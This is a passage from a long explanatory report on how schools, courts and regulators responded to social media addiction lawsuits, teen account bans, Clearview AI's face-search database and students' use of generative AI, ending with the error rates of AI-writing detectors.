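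Boninger, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, obtained Breathitt's agreement with Google, YouTube's owner, through a public records request. The district gave up its current and future claims over pupils' use of Google's products in return for $2.01 million and some training for teachers. These products include Search, Chromebook laptops and the Gemini AI system for schools, none of which was at issue in the lawsuit. Boninger recommends that other districts refuse such terms.

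Any defendant that pays to settle a lawsuit wants some assurance that the same plaintiff will not sue again. But permanently releasing a company from its customers' future claims defeats much of the purpose of making it pay, because the company then has less reason to make its product safer.

### Verdicts and settlements

Section 230 would probably have defeated a lawsuit over any particular post, so the plaintiffs sued over the design of the apps, such as their endless feeds and autoplaying videos. They argued that the companies had built products as addictive as cigarettes and aimed them at minors. In March 2026, two juries agreed with much of that argument. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had violated state law thousands of times, and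 the penalties totaled $375 million.

| Case | Result in 2026 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | Verdict of $6 million, March | Judge upheld it in June; Meta appealed in July |
| New Mexico v. Meta | Verdict of $375 million, March | Judge ordered $567 million more and limits on teenagers' use, August |
| Breathitt County v. four companies | Settlement of about $27 million, May | Closed |
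| 52 attorneys general v. Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, August | Meta has six months to change its apps |
| School districts v. YouTube | Agreement on about $3 billion, November | Districts must decide whether to sign |

A judge rejected Meta and Google's bid to overturn the "addiction" verdict in the Los Angeles case (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta has said it disagrees with the verdict and has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In New Mexico, a judge's order limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires warnings on Meta's platforms (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026).

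Critics object that nobody can separate a feed's design from its content. They argue that an endless feed of dull posts would addict no one, so a lawsuit over scrolling is partly a lawsuit over speech, which Section 230 protects. The same legal theory could be used against a small forum that cannot afford a trial. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers to think about what they are cheering for. *Public School Districts and Social Media Addiction*, from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, asks whether redesign would also reduce what young people gain from the apps. It adds that school districts want compensation for harm that fell first on their pupils, which would stretch the usual duties of a manufacturer.

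Plaintiffs must also prove that a particular feature caused a particular injury. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, says in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) that the companies have decent defences on this point but are settling "even cases they might win" because jurors dislike them. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled a Florida teenager's case before a trial set for July, and the plaintiff then dropped her claim against Meta. All four companies had settled with two more teenagers by 2 November, when Snap made its deal in the week lawyers were due to open the case.

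Judges chose these as test cases so that a few verdicts would help both sides put a value on thousands of other cases. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that a settled test case gives the other plaintiffs almost no information. The next chances for a verdict are a federal trial on 8 February 2027 involving the Tucson and Charleston school districts, and three Los Angeles cases set for 16 March, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

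Meta's settlement with the states has changed more than any verdict so far. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the main deal is worth up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, which is why reports of its size differ. Meta has six months to change the apps from the day a federal judge signed the main agreement, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Under-18s will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access to their feeds from midnight to 6 am and notifications silenced during school hours. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Direct messages are exempt. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years. Florida's attorney general refused to join because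 he thought the terms were too weak.

For years Meta offered teenagers time limits as an option or a reminder. It has now agreed to make one the default, which shows that the earlier design was a choice. The change matters even though teenagers can get around the limit by borrowing someone else's account.

Meta holds back about 30% of the settlement money, roughly $5.3 billion, unless YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and pay matching sums. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour per app and its night block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta does well either way, because it keeps the $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse, and if they agree, they lose teenagers' time too. Even the full $18 billion, spread over ten years, is less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, which was about $200 billion in 2025. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media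 Harms* (2026) notes that the deal does not affect the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

### How much harm is there?

The burden of adapting depends partly on how much social media harms adolescents, and researchers agree on less than the plaintiffs in the lawsuits imply. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the whole population, although it can harm some adolescents and help others. In 2025, Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge 26 claims. Most agreed that adolescents' mental health had worsened in several Western countries and that heavy use of phones and social media goes together with poor sleep and attention problems. They considered the evidence of causation weaker, and the evidence for age limits and school phone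 bans only preliminary.

Experiments suggest that quitting social media has small average effects on how people feel. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who gave up Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 American election felt better by 0.06 standard deviations, and those who gave up Instagram by 0.04. Either gain would move a typical person up about two places in a line of a hundred people ranked by how good they feel. The volunteers were adults, and thirteen-year-old girls may react differently. The effect may also differ when a whole class leaves a network together, rather than one person leaving while all their friends stay.

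A small average effect can hide severe harm to a minority of children, and those are the children a school counsellor spends her day with. Some of Breathitt's costs don't depend on this debate. When pupils film a fight and post it, an assistant principal has to deal with it whether or not scrolling causes depression. The research matters much more for the $60 million programme than for the staff time already spent.

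### Phone bans and other work by schools

While the lawsuits went on, schools limited phone use in the one place they controlled, the school building. More than 30 American states now have laws or policies that restrict pupils' phones. Some schools ask pupils to keep phones in their bags, and others lock the phones in pouches until the last bell.

In a study published in 2025, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, of which 20 restricted phones and 10 allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but they had no better mental wellbeing and spent about as much time on their phones over the whole week. They seem to have made up the time at home. The researchers looked at each school only once, so they could not tell whether schools with more troubled pupils had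 been quicker to restrict phones, a pattern that would make the bans look less useful than they are.

David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) tracked a large Florida school district that banned phones in 2023, comparing schools with heavy phone use to schools with light use. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black pupils, and then began to fall back. In the second year, test scores rose by about one percentile. Unexcused absences also dropped, which may explain much of the gain in scores.

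The study with the strongest design was done in India, where Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of nearly 17,000 students at 10 colleges had to hand in their phones before class. Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked student up about three places in a class of 100, and weaker students gained the most. These were college students, so the result may not apply to twelve-year-olds.

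A phone ban seems to help lessons a little but to have little effect on evenings, when teenagers do most of their scrolling. Teachers also have to enforce it, heads have to hear the appeals, and schools in Florida suspended some pupils over it in the first year. Bans are cheap compared with counsellors, though, and schools would probably want some limit on phones even if social media didn't exist, because pupils can also play games on them during lessons.

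Spokane, in Washington state, banned phones in its elementary and middle schools and in high school classrooms from autumn 2024. To fill pupils' evenings, it also spent $600,000 that year and $500,000 the next on clubs, sports and other activities. K-12 Dive, a trade publication for school administrators, reports that 65% of the district's 29,000 pupils joined at least one activity in 2025–26. Those who joined missed less school and did better in reading and mathematics, but keen pupils are also more likely to sign up, so the activities may not be the cause. Federal pandemic recovery money helped start the programme. Spokane is also suing social media companies, and its partners want any settlement to keep the clubs going.

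### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has made platforms responsible for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, listed ten services it thought the law covered, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and Reddit. Children and parents face no penalty, but a company can be fined up to A$49.5 million, about two hours of Meta's revenue.

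In January 2026, the Australian government announced that platforms had restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta alone removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The number of children affected is less clear. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates, unused accounts, or accounts of children who opened new ones.

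The regulator's own survey is a better guide. The eSafety Commissioner recruited 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, just before the law took effect, and questioned some of them again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives results for the 803 children who answered both times and were still under 16.

| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the law | Three months after |
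|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had a Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |

The law restricts accounts but still lets children view the platforms, so the fall in account ownership, by about a fifth, is a fairer measure of its effect than whether children still use them. That fall may slightly understate the effect, because the same children were several months older at the second survey and older children are more likely to have accounts. Opponents of the law can point to the second row. More than four in five children were still using the platforms, and wellbeing had hardly changed. But anyone can watch YouTube without signing in, and nearly half of the children who used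 the platforms had no account of their own.

Among the children who still had accounts, 50.2% said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The platform had estimated the age of 18.2% wrongly, by their account, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Fewer had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or a parent's help. These figures overlap because children could give several reasons. The 50.2% figure may overstate the platforms' inaction, because software can estimate a user's age from behaviour without asking. If it did so here, its estimates were wrong, since these children kept their accounts.

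These answers fit better with the view that the platforms did not carry out the ban than with the view that teenagers defeated it. Accepting a typed date of birth does not test whether age checks work. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, blames weak age checks in its summary, *Early insights from eSafety’s comprehensive evaluation project*. It found some improvement by July but still had concerns about five platforms. Because the agency enforces the law, it has a reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames the law. However, it asked Stanford University researchers to review the work, and it stated that the survey was not a finding that any company had broken the law.

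The survey cannot show how many children would get round a proper check, because few had needed to try. Napster's users started misspelling song titles only when the filters arrived, and Australian teenagers may find similar workarounds. A government-funded trial concluded in 2025 that age-checking technology could work, but that software which estimates age from a face is much less reliable for people within two or three years of 16. A strict setting would lock out many 17-year-olds, and a loose one would let in many 14-year-olds. The companies were right that some errors are unavoidable, and the law allows for them by requiring only reasonable steps.

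The survey found that some use had shifted to other services. Use of Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children reported messaging and playing online games more often. So far, these are not the dark corners that TikTok had warned of. The law also had a less expected drawback for parents. The share who did not know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, perhaps because children had become less willing to mention it.

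One modest benefit, less pressure on parents, does not depend on perfect enforcement. Parents who refuse a child an account when others allow one risk leaving that child out of the group, so they give in because other parents do. The share of parents who felt pressure to follow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and fewer children thought that those without social media were missing out. A school phone ban cannot do much about this pressure, because it does not change what other families permit at home.

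Later studies also found that most teenagers were still on social media. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that 85% of Australians aged 12 to 15 were using it. The government responded to one such study by comparing the age limit with minimum drinking ages (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Some teenagers drink despite those laws, but few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them alcohol. The comparison also suggests that enforcement against the companies was missing, since a shop that never asked for proof of age would risk its licence.

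Two days before the ban's first anniversary, Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) described a study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, seven months into the ban, and compared them with a group surveyed in February 2024. Daily use was similar in both groups. After the law began, 57 of the 136 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Only 60 had received an age-check request from any platform. The sample is small, and the two groups were different teenagers, but the results agree with the regulator's. The researchers suggested that both weak enforcement and easy workarounds might explain the findings. The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026) reported the same day that large numbers of under-16s were thought to still be on the platforms.

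To win a fine, the regulator has to prove in court which steps a company could have taken, what they would have cost and which it left out. The company holds most of that information. Investigations were still under way in July, and the government was seeking stronger powers. Researchers were due to question the children again in November and December 2026. The companies' prediction will look much more accurate if platforms begin checking every account and account ownership stays near 42%. If ownership keeps falling as the checks improve, that will show the companies could do more than they had told the senators.

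## Face search: Clearview AI and the claim that a ban is impossible

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells software that identifies people from their faces. A customer uploads a photograph of a stranger and gets back other photographs of that person from the web, with links to the pages they came from. Few people had heard of the company until January 2020, when Kashmir Hill described it in the *New York Times*. By then, hundreds of police forces were already using its software.

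### How the search works

Canadian regulators questioned the company during 2020, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) describes the process:

1. A program called a crawler visits public web pages and copies the images that contain faces, along with each page's title and address. This is known as scraping.
2. A neural network, a program that has learned from many example photographs, turns each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers. Two photographs of the same person produce similar lists.
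3. When a customer uploads a photograph, the network makes a vector from that too.
4. The program compares the new vector with all the stored ones and returns the images that match.

If Clearview used only two numbers for each face, every photograph would be a point on a map, and a search would return the points nearest to the new photograph's point. Distance works the same way with 512 numbers, but they leave far more room to keep different people apart.

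The program still places some strangers' faces close together. If it wrongly matched one in every billion pairs of photographs of different people, a search through 70 billion images would return about 70 pictures of the wrong people. In *Clearview AI founder Hoan Ton-That on weathering a global regulatory storm* (Swift, Panichi and Cropp, 2024), Ton-That, a co-founder of Clearview who was its chief executive at the time, said the app was right 99.85% of the time. That figure comes from a US government test on about 12 million photographs, a tiny fraction of what Clearview holds.

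Clearview's database had about 3 billion images at the start of 2020 and 20 billion by March 2022, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI now features 20 billion facial images* (2022). The company now advertises more than 70 billion on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page, an average of eight or nine for every person alive, though some people have hundreds and others none. The database has grown much more slowly than the company suggested it could. In early 2022, Clearview told investors that it could have 100 billion images within a year, so that "almost everyone in the world will be identifiable", according to IAPP's *Clearview AI plans to have 100B facial images in database* (2022).

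### Scalzo, Gidari and Hartzog

David Scalzo, whose firm had invested in Clearview, told Hill that there would never be privacy because information constantly increases. Read (2020), in *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible Courage!*, quotes the rest: "Laws have to determine what's legal, but you can't ban technology." Scalzo allowed that this might lead to "a dystopian future or something". His statement about laws is odd, because a ban is a law that determines what is legal. He may have meant only that no law can make people forget how to do something, which is true. But a law could still put Clearview out of business, and his money depended on that business.

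Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who taught at Stanford, had no stake in Clearview and called its work creepy. Stanford CIS's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* quotes him as expecting many more firms like it because "there is no monopoly on math". But he added that people were in trouble "absent a very strong federal privacy law", so he evidently thought a law could help.

The argument about mathematics is weaker for face search than for encryption. Google researchers published a full description of a face-recognition network, FaceNet, in 2015, and free versions of similar programs soon followed. But unlike encryption, face search also needs billions of photographs with some clue to who is in them. A law can act on the company that collects, stores and pays for those photographs, or on its customers.

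Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor then at Northeastern University, wanted a complete ban on face recognition in the United States. He told Hill that the country had relied on firms to restrain themselves and that money was now breaking that restraint. He saw no way to get the benefits without "crippling abuse". That last point is open to challenge, since a country might permit some uses and forbid others.

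### What Google and Facebook held back

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that face recognition was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and then decided not to release. He called the possibilities for misuse "very concerning", according to the Free Speech Project's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI defends use of its controversial technology* (2020). Google still published its FaceNet method but did not release the product. In 2018, it said its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

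From 2010, Facebook used face recognition to suggest names for friends in its users' photographs, but it did not let users search for strangers. Business Insider reported in 2019 that Facebook's engineers had built, and then dropped, an app that named colleagues when an employee pointed a phone at them. In November 2021, Facebook shut down face recognition on its network and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. It also had a financial reason, because eight months earlier a judge had approved its $650 million settlement of a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law.

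The companies best placed to offer face search to the public thus chose not to for most of a decade. Clearview, a start-up with a few engineers, built it anyway, but the large firms' restraint kept face search from the billions of people who used Google and Facebook. The large firms also had more to lose than Clearview did, and a law that threatens huge damages will deter a rich company more than one with little money.

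### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people and get their written consent before it collects a fingerprint or a faceprint, the numerical record of a face. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law carelessly and $5,000 if it does so knowingly or recklessly. In May 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview on behalf of groups that work with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers, among others. That month Clearview told a court that it was cancelling its private accounts. The two sides settled in May 2022, on terms that the ACLU of Illinois' *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* lists:

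- Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States, with narrow exceptions.
- It may not give access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.
- It must stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' approval.
- It must let Illinois residents block their faces from search results, and try for five years to filter out photographs taken in the state.

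Clearview's clients had included Walmart and the National Basketball Association (Newcomb, 2020, *What is Clearview AI*). The federal appeal judge David Hamilton writes in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that its only customers since the settlement have been government agencies and their contractors. A law in Illinois, which has fewer than 13 million people, therefore closed the private market to Clearview in all fifty states. The settlement's five-year terms expire in May 2027, and Illinois police will then be free to buy access again unless the state legislature acts.

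The same law did a poor job of compensating people. One million Illinois residents claiming $1,000 each would have a combined claim of $1 billion, but investors had valued the whole company at $225 million in January 2024. Lawyers in a separate class action therefore accepted a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million on paper, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025). Class members would have been paid mainly if somebody bought the company or it sold shares to the public, so people who objected to Clearview would have had a reason to hope it prospered.

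A federal appeal court threw out that deal on 13 July 2026. Hamilton objected that Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one, and that nobody had represented that last group in the negotiations. He found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in shares. He also thought Clearview "was not likely to agree to a settlement that surrendered its business model".

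### European fines and the ban on scraping

European regulators relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Britain kept after it left.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
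| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries have imposed nearly €96 million in fines, and none has reported collecting any of it. Clearview has no office or known assets in the EU. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", and so far he has been right. In October 2025, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, hoping that the risk of arrest on a trip to Europe would be more effective than fines. Vlačihová writes in *60 miliard tváří* that the case is a test of European enforcement that is not going well.

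Even companies with large European offices often pay fines slowly. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine first. But Google has property in Dublin that a court could seize.

Clearview did contest the British fine. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power over a foreign company serving foreign police. A higher tribunal reversed that in October 2025. Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, held that automatically collecting and sorting data for later use can count as monitoring people's behaviour, even if no human is watching. They sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview appealed, and a three-day hearing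 began on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, which is supporting the regulator, argued that only governments can claim state immunity. Even if the regulator wins, it will still have to defend the fine itself.

Meanwhile, Clearview lost its European customers. Ton-That told Swift and colleagues that the company did no business in the EU, Britain, Canada or Australia, though police there still wrote to ask for its product. Most of its buyers in those countries had been police forces, which regulators can find and punish much more easily than they can an American start-up. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview without authorisation.

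Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of security-camera footage. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover face-recognition algorithms themselves, and European police may still compare a suspect's face with their own records, subject to other rules. It keeps Clearview from selling in the EU, but probably does not stop American officers from searching a database that contains many Europeans' faces, because the Act mainly covers systems that people sell or use in the EU, or whose results they use there.

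Clearview says it cannot remove the people of one country from its database. Australia's privacy regulator ordered it in 2021 to destroy the images it had collected there, and Ton-That replied that nobody can tell from a party photograph who is Australian. He was right, but the company already tries to filter out pictures from Illinois, and it offered Canada "best efforts" to limit images it could identify as Canadian. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued in its British appeal that an order to delete data could end its business. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that deletion is impossible.

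### Clearview's case

The best argument for Clearview is that police often have a picture of a suspect or victim but no name, and mugshots don't help if the person has never been arrested. Ton-That (2023) reported in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to US senators, that a Homeland Security team had used the software to identify 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. He also cited the case of a Florida man who faced 15 years in prison over a fatal car crash. The man's lawyer used Clearview to find a witness from police video, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Ukrainian agencies had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*.

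Nobody has measured how many of these people investigators would have found by other means, and the company chooses which successes to publicise. Still, abused children in photographs are hard to identify any other way, and under a complete ban some of them would stay unidentified for longer. In December 2023, a Vermont judge cited benefits such as identifying people who attacked the US Capitol in 2021, and declined to rule that the harm to privacy outweighed them.

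Clearview also claims a constitutional right to run its service. It argues that, like Google, it collects photographs anyone can see and returns them in response to a query, and that American law protects gathering and sharing public information as free speech. The ACLU answers that measuring a face is conduct rather than speech, more like making a DNA profile from traces left on a water bottle than like forwarding a photograph. An Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, but the parties settled before any higher court could decide the question.

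Ton-That told the senators that every technology goes through "innovation, adoption, and then regulation". He welcomed regulation and described safeguards the company had added, including a form on which officers must enter a case number and a reason before each search. But in that order, the public bears the consequences of mistakes made during adoption before anyone writes the rules.

### Who had to adjust

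People who want to stay out of the database have to act one at a time, and whether they can depends on where they live. An Illinois resident can block her face from the results, but only by sending Clearview a photograph of it. The settlement made the company spend $50,000 on advertising this option, less than half a cent per resident. Californians can ask for deletion under state law. People in states without such a law have neither right. In July 2025, a bipartisan group of states asked the appeals court to insist on at least one nationwide opt-out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Clearview could run a single opt-out, which would cost much less than fifty separate ones.

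Police forces wrote their own rules, or had none. New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using Clearview in January 2020, days after Hill's article. San Francisco had already banned its police from using face recognition, and Austin did the same later in 2020. In May 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that officers in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, at least 13 times in Austin and five in San Francisco. The bans pushed some searches to other forces, but the number reported is small for two large cities over several years.

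Mistaken matches have harmed people who never chose to use the product. In 2020, Clearview AI's lawyers told a congressional committee that the company knew of no false identification that had led to an arrest, and that critics alleged only "speculative harms". In November 2022, police near Atlanta stopped Randal Reid on his way to a Thanksgiving dinner and arrested him over handbags bought with stolen credit cards in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. A detective there had relied on a Clearview match, which his warrant application described only as "a credible source". Reid spent six days in jail, and his family paid lawyers thousands of dollars.

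Officers can prevent most such arrests with little effort by checking a match against other evidence. Detroit agreed to require this in 2024, when it paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested using another company's software. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone.

Other errors are harder to detect. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* reports that a search for a man named Sant returned some pictures of a different man and his family, which were then linked to Sant in Homeland Security's internal databases. That family would have had no reason to ask for a correction, because nobody was required to tell them about the error.

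### Police growth, rivals and smart glasses

Use of Clearview by American police kept growing during the lawsuits. By 2024 officers had run 2 million searches, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has a $9.2 million contract with the company, and Customs and Border Protection signed its own agreement in February 2026. Clearview is also testing a tool that can find a matched person's possible addresses, employers and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. In 2020 it had reassured Canadian regulators that it held no names or addresses with its images.

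Gidari was also right that more such companies would appear. PimEyes, a site that began in Poland, lets anyone search the web by face for a monthly fee. In 2024, two Harvard students connected PimEyes to Meta's camera glasses and a language model, and showed they could learn the names and home addresses of strangers on the street. They did not release their code, but other programmers could build the same system. No privacy law has yet kept determined users from searching for a face.

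Ordinary people are more likely to get face search from a large company that builds it into something they already own. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had put the parts of a feature called NameTag into the phone app for its glasses. The feature would tell the wearer when it recognised someone. Meta had said publicly that it was still thinking the idea through. The app was on more than 50 million phones, though Meta had not enabled the feature for users. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that the next day's version of the app no longer had the code, and that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone described the feature as exploratory.

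Meta's restraint of 2021 may therefore prove to be a postponement, which is how Kelly described most bans. But the reaction in June took hours, while Clearview has ignored French and Dutch regulators for years. Scalzo was right that nobody can ban the method, but if he meant that the law cannot decide who sells it, to whom, and at what legal risk, he was wrong. Illinois took away Clearview's private customers, and Europe took away its European police customers. Meta has already paid $650 million under the Illinois law and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over face recognition, so before it switches on a feature that scans passers-by in Chicago, it has to consider what that would cost.

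## Generative AI in schools and universities

Police forces could decide whether to buy face search, but schools had no such choice about ChatGPT because their pupils got it first. OpenAI released ChatGPT free on 30 November 2022. Students could already pay somebody to write an essay, but that took days and left a trail, whereas a chatbot could write one in seconds. Universities' plagiarism software was little help because it searches for passages that match existing documents, and a chatbot's sentences are new.

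Teachers set essays largely to find out whether a student has read something and thought about it, and they learn much less from an essay that anyone can generate. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested whether their university's markers would notice exam answers written by AI. They submitted answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to online psychology exams that students sat at home, using 33 invented names. The markers, who had not been told, raised no concern about 94% of these answers. The AI answers received marks about half a grade boundary above those of real students. In early 2025, 88% of British undergraduates surveyed by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, said they had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year before. Only 18% said they had put its text directly into what they handed in.

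### What the firms told teachers

In the January 2023 interview in which he told schools to adapt, Altman said OpenAI might find ways to help teachers spot a chatbot's writing, but that "a determined person is going to get around them". That June, at Keio University in Tokyo, he called ChatGPT "sort of like a calculator for words" and said teaching and evaluation would have to change.

The remark was correct about determined people but did not address everyone else. The calculator comparison is weaker, because a calculator does one step of a problem that the pupil still has to set up, while a chatbot can do the whole assignment. A teacher can also enforce a calculator ban by walking past the desks, but can't watch pupils who use a chatbot at home.

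By 2025, the firms were selling or giving schools tools to help them adapt. Anthropic launched Claude for Education that April, with a mode that "guides students' reasoning process rather than providing answers". In July, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which takes students through a problem in steps "instead of just getting an answer". Google offered students in several countries a free year of its paid AI plan. The Anthropic and OpenAI modes show that a firm can offer a chatbot that holds back the answer, but a student can switch study mode off when the steps become tedious.

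Also in July 2025, the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about one in ten of those in the United States. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million, which is less than $60 a teacher. The union argued that teachers would have more say over AI in classrooms if they understood it, and they need the training whoever pays for it. But the sponsors get teachers who know how to use their products, and a course the sponsors fund is unlikely to teach them when not to use those products.

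### The work that fell to institutions

Generative AI created several new tasks for schools and universities, including training teachers. The research organisation RAND found that 48% of American school districts had trained teachers in AI by autumn 2024, twice the share of a year earlier. Universities also had to rewrite assessments. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen over two years by about 30% at Texas A&M University and 80% at the University of California, Berkeley. Staff have to supervise these exams and read the handwriting.

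British universities recorded nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, according to figures obtained by the *Guardian*. That was 5.1 cases for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Judging by the Reading experiment, these were probably a small part of the cheating, but each case took up staff time and a hearing or similar process.

In April 2026, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional body and union, asked more than 200 of its members how AI had affected their work. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) reports that they complained of heavier workloads, worse learning and more surveillance. The association does not present the survey as representative, and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer it. Several respondents who use AI said it was filling in for teaching assistants, graders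 and office staff whom their universities no longer employed. One respondent said librarians at their university had been told to use AI to cover for missing colleagues, who would not be replaced. A law professor said that for those who do not use AI, the volume of work was "becoming unmanageable". In such a department, professors take up AI because of staffing decisions, and their use then counts as evidence that everyone is adopting it.

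The tools also save some teachers time. In a 2025 Gallup survey, a third of American schoolteachers used AI every week, and they estimated that it saved them nearly six hours a week. These figures are self-reported, but even half that saving would help a lot for teachers who mark work at home.

The largest burden may come years later. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) says that students in subjects where each course builds on the last now reach advanced classes less prepared, partly because they relied on AI in earlier ones. The association campaigns on staff workloads, and lecturers who blame AI cannot easily separate its effects from those of the pandemic. If the association is right, lecturers in the later courses are having to teach what students should have learned earlier.

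### Detectors and false accusations

OpenAI released its own detector on 31 January 2023. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Other detectors stayed on sale. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors classified 61% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. They rarely misclassified essays by American eighth-graders. Most of these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, and so do people writing in a language they are still learning. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of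 the TOEFL essays, the average error rate fell to about 12%, so students who had written their own essays could reduce their risk of being flagged by using a chatbot.

If all 200 students in a course write their own essays, an AI detector that wrongly flags 9% of human writing would flag about 18 of them, and one that wrongly flags 1% would flag about two.

| Detector | Chatbot users caught | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
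|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% (OpenAI, 2023) | 10 | 14 | 58% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 36 | 1 or 2 | 4% |
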